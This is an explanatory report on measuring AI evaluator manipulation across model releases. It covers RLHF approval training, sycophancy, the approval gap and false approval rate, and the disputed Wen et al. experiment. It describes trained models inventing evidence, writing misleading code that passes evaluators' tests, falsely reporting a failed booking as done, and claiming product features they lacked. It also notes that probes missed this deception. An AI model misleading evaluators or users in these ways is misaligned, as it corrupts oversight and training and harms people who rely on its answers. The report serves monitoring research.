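# Leading indicators of evaluator manipulation across AI model generations

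## How a model can be rewarded for misleading its evaluators

Evaluator manipulation is behaviour by an AI model that makes an evaluator rate an answer more highly without improving the quality the evaluator is trying to judge. An evaluator is any person or model whose judgement is used to train a model, choose between candidate models, or decide whether to release one. The problem arises because nobody can write a complete rule for what makes a chatbot's answer good, so developers instead collect evaluators' opinions of answers and train the model to produce more of what the evaluators liked. This training rewards answers that evaluators like even when the answers are not good.

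### Training on approval

A language model begins as a base model, trained to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can continue any passage but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows a large base model from Meta completing a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model supplies the right name, then continues with text about gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and a central part of it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's InstructGPT set the standard recipe in 2022.

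The developer first fine-tunes the base model on example conversations, so that it answers in the manner of an assistant. Then come the comparisons. Paid labellers read a prompt with two answers and mark which they prefer, often on a graded scale that the developer later collapses into a plain win or loss. A second language model, the reward model, learns to predict these verdicts. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, r. Training adjusts the numbers until the difference between two answers matches how often people choose one over the other:

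probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean that people choose each answer half the time. If A scores one point higher, they choose it about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The formula has no term for truth, so any quality that labellers prefer raises an answer's score, whether that is correctness, length or agreeableness. Lambert lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the facts support) among the biases that pass from labellers into the data and then into the finished model.

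In the last step the model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring kind more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work from the exact solution of an idealised version of this step:

new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × r), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one

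Here β stands for how strongly training favours reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the starting model agrees 20% of the time and corrects the user otherwise, and the reward model scores agreement one point higher than correction. Agreement then rises to about 40% when β is 1 and to 65% when β is 2. This can happen without the model having a plan or any representation of the person rating it.

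Training makes a model agree more often only if the reward favours agreement and the starting model already produces some agreeing answers. Shapira and colleagues trace the bias in the reward to the labellers, since optimisation can magnify such a bias but does not create one. A developer can get a similar shift without retraining by drawing several answers from the model and showing the user only the one with the highest reward.

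### Other judgements that shape a model

Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more, while one made by a language model costs less than a cent, so language models now do much of the judging. In tests, developers also use grader models, which are language models that label or score another model's answers. AI judges have biases and blind spots. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when a model does the judging, the training target is that model's approximation of what people value.

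Users are evaluators as well. A chatbot may have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, or occasionally offer two answers and ask which is better. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this feedback appeals to companies because the data are free, satisfied users come back, and the model can adapt to individual tastes. But users often have a stake in the answer that paid labellers lack, because they are asking about their own business plans or quarrels. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), thumbs data was used as an additional reward signal in the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, which the company withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please.

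Developers also use people's judgements to choose which model to release. Before a launch, OpenAI runs an A/B test, giving a candidate model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage with those for the existing model. Public leaderboards such as Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two anonymous models, rank competing companies' products in much the same way. Selecting models like this is a form of training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that a company's repeated retraining and tuning can push recommender systems, which pick posts and videos for a feed, towards manipulative strategies even when each training run has a modest short-term goal. Similarly, a developer who builds ten versions of an assistant and ships the one users like best has optimised for approval, however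 each version was trained.

In mathematics and programming, developers can train a model without relying on evaluators' impressions, by rewarding it when its final answer matches a known one or its code passes a set of tests. Wang and colleagues point out that such checks are narrow because they cover only the result, not how the model reached it. They also don't exist for most of the advice, explanation and conversation that people want from an assistant.

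### A wrong answer that is easier to approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a reading test. A model answered a two-option question about open-access journals and chose the wrong option both before and after training on human feedback. Before this training, it defended its choice with a loose argument about what publishers might do with the money they saved. Afterwards, it offered quotations that named researchers and described gains of billions of dollars to national economies. Wen and colleagues class this evidence as fabricated. An evaluator who had three minutes to decide agreed with the model and gave the statistics as the reason.

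The wider experiment behind this example is disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the experiment's training set-up, but accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Wen and colleagues distinguish between the real quality of an answer, the judgment of a person with limited time, and the score from the reward model. Training raises the score. Sometimes it raises only the score, and the model produces padded or barely readable text that scores well because of a flaw in the reward model. Anyone who reads that text will see the failure. It is worse when human judgments rise along with the score but quality does not, because the people who would have caught the fault now miss it, including a developer who reads a few samples before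 launch. Detecting this requires a measure of verified quality, meaning a check that does not depend on the evaluator's impression, such as a known answer or software tests that the model has not seen.

Evaluators can also miss a problem because it is hidden from them. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, an assistant tries to book a ticket for a user, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The simulated users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it mentioned the error. After training on those ratings, the assistant would report that the booking had gone through or question whether the trip was a good idea.

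### What counts as manipulation

Most definitions of manipulation are narrower than the one at the head of this section. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) confines the word to influence that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a common expert usage, in which a manipulator pursues a goal by influencing someone who is not fully aware of it or does not fully understand it. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) the emphasis falls on exploiting weaknesses in how people form judgements. Carroll and colleagues sort the possible definitions along four axes:

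- incentive, or whether influencing the person raises the system's reward;
- intent, or whether the system reasons or plans its way to that influence;
- covertness, or how far the person is unaware of it;
- harm.

In training, evaluator manipulation includes both habits a model picked up because they scored well and deliberate strategies by a model that has worked out what its graders reward. The definition does not require intent, partly because intent is hard to establish. Carroll and colleagues find no agreed way to measure it in an AI system and no agreed threshold for how much of it would count. A model's written reasoning does not settle the question of intent either. When Williams and colleagues gave their trained models a hidden scratchpad, some of the notes looked like strategy, but the most striking were rationalisations, in which the model argued itself into whatever the training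 had rewarded. Another reason not to require intent is that the evaluator's mistake corrupts the next round of training in the same way with or without it.

Carroll and colleagues caution that a definition of manipulation that doesn't require intent may include accidents, as when a model hits on a misleading phrase while trying out answers at random. This is a reasonable concern for a single answer, but it matters much less for a rate measured over thousands of answers, where a stray accident has little effect. A more serious problem is that the broad definition covers both a model with a bad habit and one that can tell when somebody is testing it and behaves accordingly. The second is more dangerous, and a rise in the rate alone would not distinguish them.

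Honest persuasion also raises an evaluator's judgement of an answer, as a good answer should, but it differs from manipulation in how it does so. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes rational persuasion as succeeding only when the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. When a model explains a correct proof more clearly, the answer becomes both better and more convincing. Inventing a source only makes the answer more convincing, and the evaluator would withdraw their approval on learning of the invention. A model can also manipulate with true statements, much as the person Carroll and colleagues mention keeps a friend off a plane by describing real recent crashes.

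Inflated ratings are harder to identify when a reply's tone is part of its quality. Lambert compares two replies to someone panicking about a presentation, one brusque and one warm, with broadly similar advice. The warm reply may serve the person better, and if so it deserves a higher rating. But if the evaluator's task was to judge whether the advice is sound, the warmth should not count. Any measurement therefore has to state which quality evaluators are judging before it can show that their approval has risen more than that quality.

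Manipulation also differs from honest error. A model that makes a calculation mistake but shows its working has done nothing to make the answer look good, and a careful reader can find the mistake. A model that hides its working or overstates its confidence is manipulating its evaluators if that is what wins their approval. A single answer is seldom enough to tell the two apart. Over many answers, plain incompetence increases the number of wrong answers, while manipulation increases the share of wrong answers that evaluators accept.

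### Releases and generations

A release is any version of a model that a developer puts into use, and a generation is a family of releases built on the same base model. Product names don't reliably identify either. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly its first year in ChatGPT, each with new post-training, but kept the same name. Post-training alone can change a model a great deal. Lambert cites a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose average score on common benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 between two versions that differed only in post-training. A model's tendency to please evaluators could grow just as quickly within a generation, when there is no new base model to draw attention to the change.

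Testing a single release measures how much it misleads evaluators, but the result depends heavily on which questions the testers chose and who judged the answers. Repeating the same test on successive releases shows whether the behavior is increasing or decreasing. This trend matters because each release influences the next. Users rate the current model's answers, the developer trains the next version on those ratings, and the cycle repeats. Williams and colleagues built their simulations around this loop. Earlier models also write training examples for later ones and judge their answers, so if an earlier model rates confident prose highly, its successor can be rewarded for writing it.

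Developers revise their evaluators between rounds, retraining reward models and strengthening AI judges. Wang and colleagues argue that model and evaluator then adapt to each other, and that the process often settles on shared blind spots. But they also cite research by Wolf and colleagues in which refreshing the reward model with new human feedback slowed the drift away from real quality, though each refresh helped less than the one before.

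Models also become more capable between releases, and theory does not settle whether this makes them more or less likely to mislead evaluators. Carroll and colleagues observe that a system with little power to influence people has little to gain from trying, which suggests that the incentive grows with skill. A person with three minutes to check an answer also gets no extra time when the answers become more sophisticated. However, the analysis by Shapira and colleagues implies that a model that knows the facts reliably, whatever the user believes, seldom produces the agreeable falsehoods that training would otherwise amplify. Better knowledge could therefore reduce the problem on questions of fact while greater fluency worsens it on questions that are hard to check.

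Deciding between these possibilities requires measurement. Four quantities might show that evaluator manipulation is getting worse from one release to the next before the harm is done: the gap between approval and verified correctness, the rate of sycophancy, the size of a model's effect on people's beliefs and actions, and the gap between what users like at once and what they endorse later. Each is useful only if its values remain comparable over time and it still measures the same thing once developers begin training against it. Someone also has to decide how large a change should count as a warning.

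## What makes a measurement a leading indicator

A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before the event people want warning of. A coincident indicator changes at the same time as the event, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. The terms come from the study of recessions. The Conference Board's *Business Cycle Indicators Handbook* lists average weekly working hours among the leading indicators. Employers whose orders are falling usually cut overtime before dismissing anyone. Employment is a coincident indicator, and the average time people spend unemployed is a lagging one.

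Even good leading indicators vary in how early they warn, and they sometimes give false alarms. In the decades after 1959, the Conference Board's combined index of leading indicators turned down eight to 20 months before each recession. Under one popular rule, three monthly falls in a row signal a recession. By the Conference Board's count, this rule gave four false alarms between 1959 and 2000. Waiting for a fourth monthly fall would have cut the false alarms to two, but also the signals that came with or before a recession from nine to five. *Leading Economic Indicators and the Oncoming Recession* (Ozyildirim, 2022) reported that the index pointed to a recession starting around the end of 2022 or early 2023, but the US economy kept growing through 2023.

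Economists could check their indicators against six recessions. Nobody has a comparable record of harms from evaluator manipulation, so for now any argument for calling a measurement "leading" has to be based on how the harm comes about. The measurement should track something that normally happens on the way to the harm.

### From capability to harm

For evaluator manipulation, the path to harm has four stages. The first is capability, which is whether the model can change what people believe or do when someone asks it to. Propensity is whether the model does so unprompted. Effect is whether this behaviour leads evaluators to approve answers they should have rejected. Harm follows when a developer trains the next model on those mistaken approvals or releases a model it should have held back, and when users act on bad answers.

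Persuasion effect sizes mostly measure capability, because researchers usually instruct the model to persuade. Sycophancy rates measure propensity, because the tester asks an ordinary question and counts how often the model flatters or backs down. The approval gap measures effect by comparing evaluators' verdicts with verified answers. The endorsement gap falls between effect and harm, because by the time a user regrets advice they rated highly, they may have acted on it, and the developer may have trained on the rating.

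Measuring an earlier link in the chain gives more warning but weaker evidence, because any later link can fail. If half of all models skilled at persuasion came to use the skill unprompted, and half of those misled evaluators, an alarm based on capability alone would be right one time in four.

A low capability score can be more informative than a high one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) applies this reasoning by treating a set of research engineering tasks as a leading indicator of AI speeding up AI research. The tasks cover only a small part of a researcher's job, so a model that does poorly on them is unlikely to speed up the whole job. The argument is less convincing for persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* tested Gemini 3 Pro with about 10,000 people and found that success in one subject was a poor guide to success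 in another, with the model highly effective on investment choices and least effective on health supplements. So a model that does badly in a policy debate might still mislead someone who is checking its code.

Propensity also does not reliably predict effect. In the policy part of the same study, a grader model looked for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear, false promises and false urgency. Gemini used such cues in 30.3% of its responses when told to, and in 8.8% when told only to argue for a position. Yet participants' beliefs and actions did not differ significantly between the two conditions, and beliefs changed less in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. The 8.8% is also not a clean measure of what the model does unprompted, because the model was still instructed to win people over.

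Google DeepMind's safety report found a similar split between two releases. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when its only instruction was to help a simulated user reach a decision. In tests on people, however, the two models did not differ significantly in how far they changed beliefs and behaviour. The increase in cues could be a harmless change of style or an early sign of greater influence, and one pair of releases is too little evidence to tell which. The participants were also forming opinions on public policy, which is a different task from judging whether an answer is correct.

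These results are a reason to measure several links at once. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) found that capability and propensity together predicted models' behaviour better than either did alone, although the traits it tested, such as risk aversion, did not include manipulation. It also notes that more capability always helps with a task, whereas a propensity can be too weak or too strong. A falling sycophancy rate is therefore not always an improvement, because a model can become too ready to contradict users who are right.

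Much of the existing guidance focuses on the first link. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) treats capability as the most important risk indicator for developers to set limits on. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by contrast, recommends that Google DeepMind also monitor indicators other than capability.

In *Thinking about process safety indicators*, Hopkins (2009) uses refineries and gas plants to develop a rule for choosing what to measure. The rule is to count harmful events if they are common enough to give a meaningful rate, and otherwise to count their nearest precursor that is. A refinery may go decades without a major explosion while recording hundreds of leaks a year, so it should count leaks. By this rule, the main indicator of evaluator manipulation should be the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve,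 because developers rarely withdraw a release but testers can collect thousands of verdicts on wrong answers. Measures of persuasion and sycophancy are still useful because they may change sooner.

Hopkins also found that safety guidance used "leading" and "lagging" inconsistently, and concluded that the labels mattered little. But the labels still need a reference point. A rise in false approvals lags the training that taught a model to mislead, but leads the next round of training on the same kind of feedback.

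### Separating quality from appearance

Evaluators judge an answer partly on its quality and partly on how good it looks. A simple model of this is:

probability of approval = a × quality + b × appearance

Quality is 1 if an independent check finds the answer correct and 0 if the check finds it wrong. Appearance runs from 0 to 1 and covers whatever makes an answer look good whether or not it is, such as a confident tone, flattery or citations that nobody will check. The weights a and b describe the evaluator. An expert with plenty of time has a high a and a low b, while a hurried evaluator has the reverse.

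Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.4. The current release gets half its answers right and has an appearance of 0.5. Evaluators approve 80% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so they approve 50% overall. The developer then tests two possible successors.

| | Correct answers | Appearance | Overall approval | Approval of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current release | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 20% |
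| Successor A | 60% | 0.50 | 56% | 20% |
| Successor B | 50% | 0.65 | 56% | 26% |

Evaluators like both successors equally, but only A is better than the current release. We can't distinguish them by overall approval because it rises with both quality and appearance. Wrong answers all have zero quality, so the increase in their approval rate from 20% to 26% must come from appearance. A good leading indicator similarly responds to appearance when quality stays fixed.

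In practice, as models improve, their remaining mistakes tend to be on harder questions, where evaluators would miss more of them even if the presentation had not changed. Evaluators can also become more hurried or more trusting between tests, which changes a and b. A fair comparison of two releases therefore also requires keeping the questions and the evaluators constant.

### What a good indicator has to do

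An indicator should first isolate appearance from quality. A figure that tracks the wrong thing can mislead. Before a fire and explosion in March 2005, BP's Texas City refinery had a recorded injury rate a third of the industry average. Hopkins explains that injury rates mostly reflect falls, vehicle accidents and the like, and are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. Leaks and other losses of containment, which do bear on that risk, rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. User satisfaction could mislead an AI developer in the same way, by staying high while wrong answers became harder to spot.

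An indicator must also be repeatable, so that a change in the number reflects a change in the model. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) excludes any benchmark that relies on another AI system for scoring, on the grounds that changing the scorer invalidates earlier results. This would rule out any sycophancy test that uses a grader model, which seems too strict when testers can keep the old answers and rescore them with the new grader. The paper also excludes benchmarks on which the best models already score close to the maximum, since these can no longer show a difference.

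A leading indicator has to give a warning while someone can still act on it. The Conference Board excludes quarterly figures from its business cycle indicators because they come out too slowly. For AI models, the deadline is the next release decision or the next round of training. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. A survey of users a month after launch would have come too late to prevent that release, but it could have informed the next one. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds low enough to flag a model that might reach a danger level before the next scheduled assessment.

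Finally, an indicator should be hard to improve without fixing the problem. Hopkins warns that people have a reason to manage a number once their rewards depend on it. A company can truthfully report more staff trained in safety by shortening the course, whereas equipment failures are harder to disguise. Similarly, a developer could train a model to stop using stock compliments, and a count of those phrases would fall even if the model still endorsed bad plans. The false approval rate is harder to improve artificially, although it would also fall if evaluators became suspicious of everything. Testers can detect this by also reporting how many correct answers evaluators approve.

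The Conference Board combines several economic series because it found none that fully met its standards. The measures of evaluator manipulation have similar weaknesses. For instance, persuasion effect sizes do not isolate the effect of appearance, and the endorsement gap often arrives late.

### Hard cases

If a model becomes better at persuading people of true things, its persuasion effect size would rise, and so might approval of its correct answers, but the false approval rate and the endorsement gap need not change. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* calls its measure "persuasive efficacy" because it counts changes of mind from both honest and manipulative arguments. Separating the two is difficult because the same speaker can use both. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, describe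 a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise while shaming the client about their body. A more practical test is to have the model argue for false claims as well. If it persuades people of these just as well, its success does not depend on being right, and developers should check whether it misleads evaluators. There is little cause for alarm if it succeeds only with true claims.

Clearer writing helps evaluators see mistakes, but it can look like manipulation because it raises approval without making more answers correct. The model above represents the benefit as a higher weight on quality. If a rises to 0.8 and b falls to 0.2, evaluators approve 90% of the current release's correct answers and only 10% of its wrong ones. Overall approval stays at 50%, so a developer who watched only that figure would miss the improvement. The change would be worrying only if false approvals rose,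 because the new style would then be making mistakes more convincing.

Flattery can raise the sycophancy rate without raising the false approval rate. For example, an assistant might praise every programmer's question while the programmers accept and reject the same code as before. If the programmers also give more thumbs-up ratings, and the developer trains on those ratings, the flattery has still influenced evaluators, and the next model will probably flatter more. If the ratings do not change either, the developer can treat the rise in sycophancy as a reason to test again at the next release. Some people would still object. El-Sayed and colleagues note that many accounts of manipulation consider the process itself harmful, even when it fails.

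The last case is a model that is good at persuasion but never uses the skill on evaluators. Persuasion effect sizes would be high, while sycophancy and false approval rates stayed flat. This should concern anyone worried about misuse, because a propagandist can instruct the model to persuade. Google DeepMind's danger level for manipulation is about this kind of misuse, so it relies mainly on tests of whether people change their minds. For evaluator manipulation, the high score means that lack of skill is no longer an obstacle. The developer should therefore measure propensity after every update, in ways that the model is unlikely to recognise as a test.

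## The gap between approval and correctness

The approval gap is the share of a model's answers that evaluators approve minus the share that are correct. If evaluators approve 60% of answers and an independent check finds 50% correct, the gap is 10 percentage points. Measuring the gap requires a yes-or-no verdict on each answer and a reliable check of the same answers, so the measure suits tasks such as reading comprehension and programming. Preference leaderboards don't provide these verdicts because their visitors only choose between two answers.

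The same verdicts and checks also give the false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators approve.

### How the two measures are related

Let c be the share of answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that evaluators approve, and f the false approval rate. Every approved answer is either correct or wrong, so:

overall approval = c × t + (1 − c) × f

Subtracting c from both sides gives the gap:

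approval gap = (1 − c) × f − c × (1 − t)

The first term is the share of all answers that were wrong but approved by evaluators, and the second is the share that were correct but rejected. These mistakes offset each other. If a model were right half the time and its evaluators tossed a coin for every verdict, the gap would be zero even though the verdicts would be worthless.

The gap can also shrink while wrong answers become more convincing, as in this example of two releases.

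| | Release A | Release B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers (c) | 50% | 70% |
| Approval of correct answers (t) | 80% | 85% |
| Approval of wrong answers (f) | 40% | 50% |
| Overall approval | 60% | 74.5% |
| Approval gap | 10 points | 4.5 points |
| Wrong answers approved, per 100 answers | 20 | 15 |

For release B, overall approval is 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.50, or 74.5%. The gap has more than halved, but only because B gives fewer wrong answers. Evaluators now approve half of the wrong answers they see, up from 40%. The share of all verdicts that are mistaken would also hide this increase, since it falls from 30% to 25.5%.

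B is still the safer model on these questions, because evaluators approve 15 wrong answers per 100 from B instead of 20. But people tend to give a better model harder work. If B got only half of the harder questions right, and evaluators approved right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, they would approve 25 wrong answers per 100 and the gap would be 17.5 points. A developer who reports only the gap would get no warning of this, so developers have to report the false approval rate beside it.

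### An experiment with timed evaluators

Wen and colleagues measured both approval and correctness before and after training on feedback. Their reading questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Groups of three to five readers with no time limit had established the correct answers. Wen and colleagues cut each question's four options to two, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and had the model choose one and argue for it. Their programming tasks came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 software tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

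The models were small, with about seven billion parameters. For reading, Wen and colleagues ran the training twice with different reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about reading questions, and the other from general preferences collected by the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's.

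Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the reading answers. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model they were judging. Each comparison used 250 questions.

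| Training set-up | Change in approval | False approval rate | Mistaken verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed, so the gap between approval and correctness widened by roughly as much as approval rose. Wen and colleagues report in their abstract that false approval rose by 24.1% for reading and 18.3% for programming. These figures are percentage points, and the relative increases are 59% and 62%. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of its reading answers, which is worse than the 50% error rate expected from random guessing.

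Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rate only on questions that both versions of the model had answered wrongly, so these increases do not come from the trained model making its mistakes on harder questions. The evaluators also kept trying. Readers used their full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most evaluators, ranging from 71% of them in one reading set-up to 90% in programming, so a few gullible people cannot explain the result.

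Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers, or on the complete set of software tests. Correctness improved, and false approvals rose much less than under the imperfect rewards. This suggests that the flaws in those rewards caused the effect, and that reinforcement learning does not automatically produce it.

### How the trained models won approval

Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer. It might start by defending option A and end by defending option B, which an attentive reader would notice. After training, its arguments were more consistent, its remaining errors of logic were harder to spot, and the evidence it invented sounded more relevant. It also quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, so an evaluator could confirm that a quotation was genuine and still be misled. More evaluators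 said they were 100% confident in wrong answers than before training.

The trained programming model wrote wrong programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of, usually three to five, while the untrained model's wrong programs typically failed the first. In one case the evaluator approved the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, but caught the error in the untrained model's program, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's code was also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People who could not follow it relied on their own tests, which it passed. It also avoided the obvious mistakes that experienced programmers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

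Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the misleading programs without relying on evaluators. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe scored 99.3% in that test, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. On the feedback-trained model, it did little better than guessing, even with the best of the many settings Wen and colleagues tried. This may be because the sleeper agent had a distinct bad mode for the probe to find, while the feedback-trained model had learned to write misleading programs as its normal behavior. Success at catching deliberately planted deception is weak evidence that a detector will catch deception that arises from rewards.

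### Faults in the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found the faults in this experiment when they tried to build on it. In their critique for ICLR Blogposts, they report that the reading models they trained gave the same letter about 98% of the time, always A in some runs and always B in others. They found a possible reason in the training code, which cut every passage to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened passages and judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. Since the model usually could not determine the right answer and the reward model could not have recognised it, the main way left to earn more reward was to argue more plausibly.

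Chandna and colleagues then repaired the version with the general reward by supplying the full passages, replacing Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, and having the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had slipped from about 52% to about 50%.

This is strong evidence against the original reading result, but the rerun has limits. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, yet the original pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little about the questions, but it does not produce the original pattern on its own, so the newer model or the new prompts must also have mattered.

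They also did not repeat the human evaluation, so their rerun measured c but not f, which can rise while c improves, as in release B. A model that answers 72% of questions correctly might defend its wrong answers to the other 28% more convincingly than it did before training. Chandna and colleagues think that a model would generally have to exploit its reward model before it could mislead people, which makes this less likely. Settling the question would require new human verdicts on the repaired model's wrong answers.

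*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a longer version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They point out that popular training software commonly shortens its inputs, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid this. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They also maintain that the deception was unintended.

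Busy evaluators often judge an answer without reading what it is based on, but that does not justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The original paper described its methods as standard practice and did not mention the missing text. As one commenter on the forum post notes, later papers have cited the experiment as a natural example of the problem, which it was not.

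Evaluators did approve many more wrong answers from the trained models, and the critique disputes only what made those models so convincing. The experiment therefore shows that the false approval rate can detect a model that misleads people, even when those people are paid to be right. The reading figures should not be used to estimate the effect of ordinary training.

The programming result is more reliable. The training code cut off about 35% of the programming prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the experiment. The 18-point rise also comes from a small model and a deliberately weak reward, so it gives little indication of the size of the effect in a commercial assistant.

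There is also a theoretical reason to expect large differences between set-ups. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows mathematically that when two kinds of answer earn almost the same reward, a tiny change in the reward can change which kind is the best strategy. If truthful and merely persuasive answers score almost equally, modestly revising the reward model could suddenly increase false approvals. A low rate in one release would then be only limited evidence that the rate will be low in the next.

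### Satisfied customers and misleading language

Missing information was a fault in the reading experiment, but it is normal for many real users. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a shopping assistant whose customers could see the prices of three products but not their features. A customer who needed a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, for example, would have to rely on the assistant to find out which ones had it. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for statements made without regard for their truth.

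The models they tested came from an earlier project, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which had trained them to satisfy customers at the end of the conversation. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and gave the feedback. After this training, more than 80% of responses received the top satisfaction rating, which Liang and colleagues describe as a 48% increase.

OpenAI's o3-mini then labelled the responses for four kinds of misleading language. Liang and colleagues repeated the labelling on BullshitEval, a set of prompts covering 100 assistant roles such as financial adviser, and on a set of political questions. The table gives the increases as they report them, but they do not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative changes.

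| Kind of language | Meaning | Shopping | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent wording with no substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
| Paltering | True statements chosen to mislead | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague wording that avoids commitment | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

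All four became more common on all three sets, but they rose much more in the shopping conversations, where the models had been trained. In the vacuum cleaner example, the untrained assistant named the two products with a HEPA filter and recommended the cheaper one, at $302. The trained assistant promoted a $268 vacuum, saying it "may meet your requirement", although its information did not specify the type of filter.

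How far these labels can be trusted depends on how closely the grader's judgments match people's. To test this, Liang and colleagues had 1,200 participants judge responses to 30 BullshitEval scenarios, with ten people deciding whether each response contained a given kind of misleading language. The participants barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement ranged from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims.

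The grader agreed with the majority of participants in 90% of cases for unverified claims, 83% for weasel words, and 70% for both paltering and empty rhetoric. The figure for weasel words is inflated because one label was so common that a grader could score well by repeating it. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.80 for unverified claims, about 0.4 for paltering and empty rhetoric, and only 0.21 for weasel words. The grader matched the majority every time when at least 80% of participants agreed, but those are the easiest cases. In a second study, 300 participants read the grader's reasoning first and accepted its labels 89–96% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced them.

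A grader that makes random mistakes can still reveal a real trend. Suppose it labels 70% of responses correctly, both when paltering is present and when it is absent. A true rise of 50 points between the two models would then be measured as 20 points. It would be more serious if the grader labels some other change, such as a pushier sales tone, as paltering. This may be happening, since the human check did not include the shopping conversations where the largest increases appeared.

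Liang and colleagues also have firmer evidence that depends less on interpretation. They compared the assistant's claims about a product with the product information it had received. The grader only had to identify whether the assistant had said the product had the required feature. When the information did not specify the feature, the Llama-3 assistant claimed it was present 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When the information showed that the product lacked the feature, such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The older Llama-2 assistant changed in much the same way.

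The assistant had not simply lost track of the facts. Liang and colleagues asked the model separately whether each product had the feature, and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief. They then calculated an index of indifference to truth:

index = 1 − |correlation between belief and claim|

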